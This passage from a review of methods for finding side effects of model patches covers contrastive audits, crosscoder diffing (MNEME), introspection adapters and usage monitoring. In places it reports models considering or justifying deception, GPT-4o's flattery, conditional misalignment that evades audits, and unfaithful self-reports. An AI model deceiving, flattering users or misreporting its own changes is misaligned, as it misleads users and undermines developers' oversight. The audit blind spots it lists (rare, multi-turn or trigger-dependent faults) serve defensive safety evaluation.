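| Harry Potter removed from Llama 2 7B | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The first change had the broadest effects. As expected, the new model analysed prompts step by step. It also rejected harm more consistently and described itself as an AI without personal goals, while the original sometimes took on human personas and considered deception. A side effect can be an improvement, so someone has to judge whether each difference the audit finds is good or bad.

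The ten edits are a closer match to a patch. Pope and colleagues made them with ROME, a method that writes single facts directly into the model's parameters. Two of the new facts were that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died, and that Mohammad Naseem lived in Tajikistan. The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts. When prompts were about entertainers, the original model listed their film and television roles, while the edited model often described the same people as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human-rights awards. The hypothesis that the edit caused this change had an AUC of 0.877 on prompts about entertainers but only 0.555 on others.

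The edited model also tended to turn open prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, perhaps because the edits used a question format. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test on the Persona statements detected almost none of this. The test compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which changed by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

The link to Albania is plausible because the edits included Tirana, but they did not include Belarus. Ten edits about another region, such as South America, would test the explanation directly.

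The Harry Potter case shows that an audit's findings can depend on the choice of prompts. An auditor who used only the Persona prompts would have found no difference. With the BOLD prompts, the audit found that the new model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. None of the audit's hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild, with no AUC above 0.644.

### What the audit can miss

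The audit finds common changes better than rare ones. Suppose a new trait appears in a share $s$ of the new model's answers, the testing model always recognises it, and its scores for all other answers are random. The AUC is then $0.5+s/2$. In the three case studies, the weakest accepted hypotheses had AUCs of roughly 0.57 to 0.62, which corresponds to a trait in about 14% to 24% of the answers in a group. The audit would miss a fault in 1% of answers unless the fault was much more common in some group of prompts. Pope and colleagues also cut answers off after 112 word pieces and did not test longer conversations, so the audit would also miss a fault that develops over several turns.

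An accepted hypothesis helps to tell the models apart, but some of its details may be wrong. Most hypotheses describe several differences, and a hypothesis can be accepted because just one of them is correct. GPT-5 also groups the accepted hypotheses into themes, such as the drift towards Albania, but Pope and colleagues didn't test the themes separately.

The result also depends on the testing model. When Pope and colleagues replaced their usual Qwen model with a Gemini model, the average number of accepted hypotheses for the ten edits fell from 29.3 to 14.0. For the reasoning model, the number barely changed, from 52.7 to 53.3. A long list is a reliable sign of a large change, but the exact number is much less informative.

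The developer also needs to audit a control model, because the statistics don't rule out the random changes that any retraining causes. A second audit is affordable, since fees for the outside models are about $0.09 per hypothesis, or about $18 for the 200 hypotheses in a row of the table. The developer also has to generate between 16,000 and 82,000 answers for each change and set of prompts.

### Changes in internal features

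A change may be visible in a model's internal vectors before anyone has found a prompt that reveals it in the model's output. Looking for such changes is called model diffing. *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the side effects of fine-tuning, using a method called MNEME that doesn't need the fine-tuning data.

MNEME runs the old and new versions of a model on the same 200 million tokens of general text or chatbot conversations. It then trains a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on the internal vectors from both versions. The crosscoder describes both sets of vectors with one shared list of about 100,000 features, and each feature has one direction in the old model and another in the new.

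To find out how much each model relies on feature $j$, MNEME leaves that feature out of its reconstruction of the vectors and calculates how much of it would best fill the gap:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\big\|h-\hat h_{-j}-\beta d_j\big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the model's real vector, $\hat h_{-j}$ is the reconstruction without the feature, and $d_j$ is the feature's direction. In an invented example, the direction is (1, 0) in both models, and the gap $h - \hat h_{-j}$ is (2, 1) in the old model and (0.5, 1) in the new one. $\beta$ then falls from 2 to 0.5, so fine-tuning has cut the feature to a quarter of its strength.

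A language model writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it most, such as "Text often appears in biblical or religious contexts." Another step sorts the descriptions by subject, giving the developer a list of subjects on which the model has changed.

Kassem and colleagues first tried this on three models from which they had removed knowledge useful for making weapons. MNEME predicted which MMLU subjects would suffer with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guesses. They then looked for harmful features in models with other kinds of fine-tuning. The alternative was to have GPT-4o guess the side effects from the subject of the training:

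| Fine-tuning data | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 92.9% | 94.1% |

These figures don't show how often MNEME raises a false alarm. For the insecure code, every feature that MNEME flagged was harmful, and its accuracy equalled the share of harmful features it found. Both can hold here only if the test contained no harmless features, in which case a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The obedience figures follow the same pattern. The paper's introduction also gives 50% instead of 68.2%.

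Another test of the insecure-code model, on a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, did include unaffected subjects. MNEME found 63% of the damaged subjects, and 91.5% of its predictions were right. But the paper's figures for the guessing methods on this test are possible only if every subject was damaged, so the comparison between MNEME and those methods is unreliable.

Even with an accurate list of features, the developer still has to work out how the model's behaviour changed. After the religion patch, MNEME might show that features for religious text had grown stronger, but not that "I love Islam" had become neutral. It examines only one layer, and it can't detect changes in subjects that the general text rarely covers. Kassem and colleagues add that the method finds correlations and can't prove that a particular change to the model caused a side effect.

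### Asking the model what changed

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, point out that model diffing locates changes but does not describe in words how a model's safety has shifted. They mention later work, including a 2026 paper by Kassem and others, that adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are more localised. They instead train a model to report the side effects of its fine-tuning.

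Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Other people had made these versions for their own purposes, so any loss of safety was probably an accident. The researchers tested them on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and compared the results with those of the original models.

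They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of added parameters that can be attached to any fine-tuned version of the same model. Its task was to answer questions such as how the model's safety had shifted on weapons. The researchers also developed a variant, DAIA, that processes a layer's original output and the change from fine-tuning separately. In the hardest test, they asked about models and categories that were both missing from the adapter's training. The answer could be "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier":

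| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Separate classifier that reads the internal vectors | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking a model directly did worse than choosing at random. DAIA was the best method for both models, but for Gemma it was less than a point better than always giving the most common answer. DAIA did better on new models when the categories were familiar, scoring 72.6% for Qwen and 60.6% for Gemma. The adapters could also write longer descriptions of what had changed, and a model judge consistently preferred these to reports from models without an adapter.

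At this accuracy, a report can help a developer decide which safety test to run first but can't replace the test. It covers only the categories the developer asks about. Reports from an adapter trained on harmful requests are unlikely to show that a chatbot has become cold or that a classifier has stopped recognising praise.

Researchers disagree about whether such reports are introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Plunkett and others fine-tuned models to choose according to random preferences. The weights the models reported giving each factor correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. But the models may only have been recalling facts about their preferences that fine-tuning had taught them. In the paper's own tests, a simple classifier that saw only the input's word vectors did as well as the models.

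*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated Plunkett's experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to make the right choices, but their self-reports received negative scores for faithfulness. This result gives developers a good reason not to trust a model's account of itself just because the model performs well.

### Watching real use

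Monitoring after release uses real requests, so nobody has to guess which prompts matter. The simplest kind counts words. Suppose a word appears in one reply in 10,000, and a new version makes it 175% more common, the increase that OpenAI measured for "goblin". In 10,000 replies, the expected count rises from 1 to 2.75, which nobody would notice. In a million replies, it rises from 100 to 275, while chance would rarely move it by more than about 30.

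Nobody knows in advance which word to watch. A program that tracks 50,000 words needs a very strict threshold to avoid many false alarms, and events in the news also change what people write about. Running the old and updated models at the same time, each for a random share of users, separates the effect of the update from the effect of the news.

Damage can also look like success in a count. After the religion patch, the classifier should label more sentences with religious words as neutral, but wrongly labelling a sentence like "I love Islam" as neutral raises the same count. A developer could find the fault by counting positive labels among sentences that contain both a religious word and "love", but would have to suspect the shortcut first.

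Complaints can reveal faults that no counter was set up to detect, if users notice them. Suppose a fault spoils one conversation in 10,000, and one affected user in 1,000 complains. A service with 500 million conversations a week would receive about 50 complaints a week, but a service with 10,000 conversations a day would receive one in nearly three years. Users of a classifier may see only totals and never learn that it mislabelled a sentence, and some people enjoy being flattered, so they may not complain about it.

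Even a company with many users can be slow to find the cause of a fault. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days but took months to trace the goblins to the Nerdy personality.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | False alarms | Dependence on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | Both models' labels and the ability to retrain | Users' time | Few, because a user confirms each error | Covers only taught concepts and sentences that GPT-3 writes |
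| Contrastive audit | Answers from both versions | About $0.09 per hypothesis, plus the answers | About 5% of accepted hypotheses, plus random effects of retraining | Strong |
| MNEME | Internal vectors of both versions | Training a crosscoder | Mostly unknown | Weaker, but the general text must cover the subject |
| Introspection adapter | Parameters, plus many fine-tuned versions of the same model | Safety tests on those versions, then little per model | Frequent on new models and categories | Covers only the categories in the questions |
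| Monitoring | Records of use and complaints | Little computing, but users suffer the faults | Many, if it tracks many words | None |

For a chatbot patch, the contrastive audit is the best place to start. It works even if the developer can access the model only through a company's service, and it takes few enough resources to repeat after every patch. CoAlign suits a classifier better, because its users can confirm each error and the new labels repair it. MNEME and the introspection adapter need more access, and the evidence for them is weaker.

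The audit's quality depends on its prompts, and monitoring can supply better ones. A developer with permission to use recent requests can run them through both versions of the model and audit the answers. The developer can then use each accepted hypothesis to decide where to write neighbour prompts, which can measure a rare fault more precisely.

Real requests still won't reveal a fault that needs an unusual trigger, such as the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. It was too rare on ordinary questions for the audit to detect, but was probably common enough to detect on prompts that resembled the training data. So a developer who has the patch's training data should also test prompts in the same format as that data, even if users rarely write that way.
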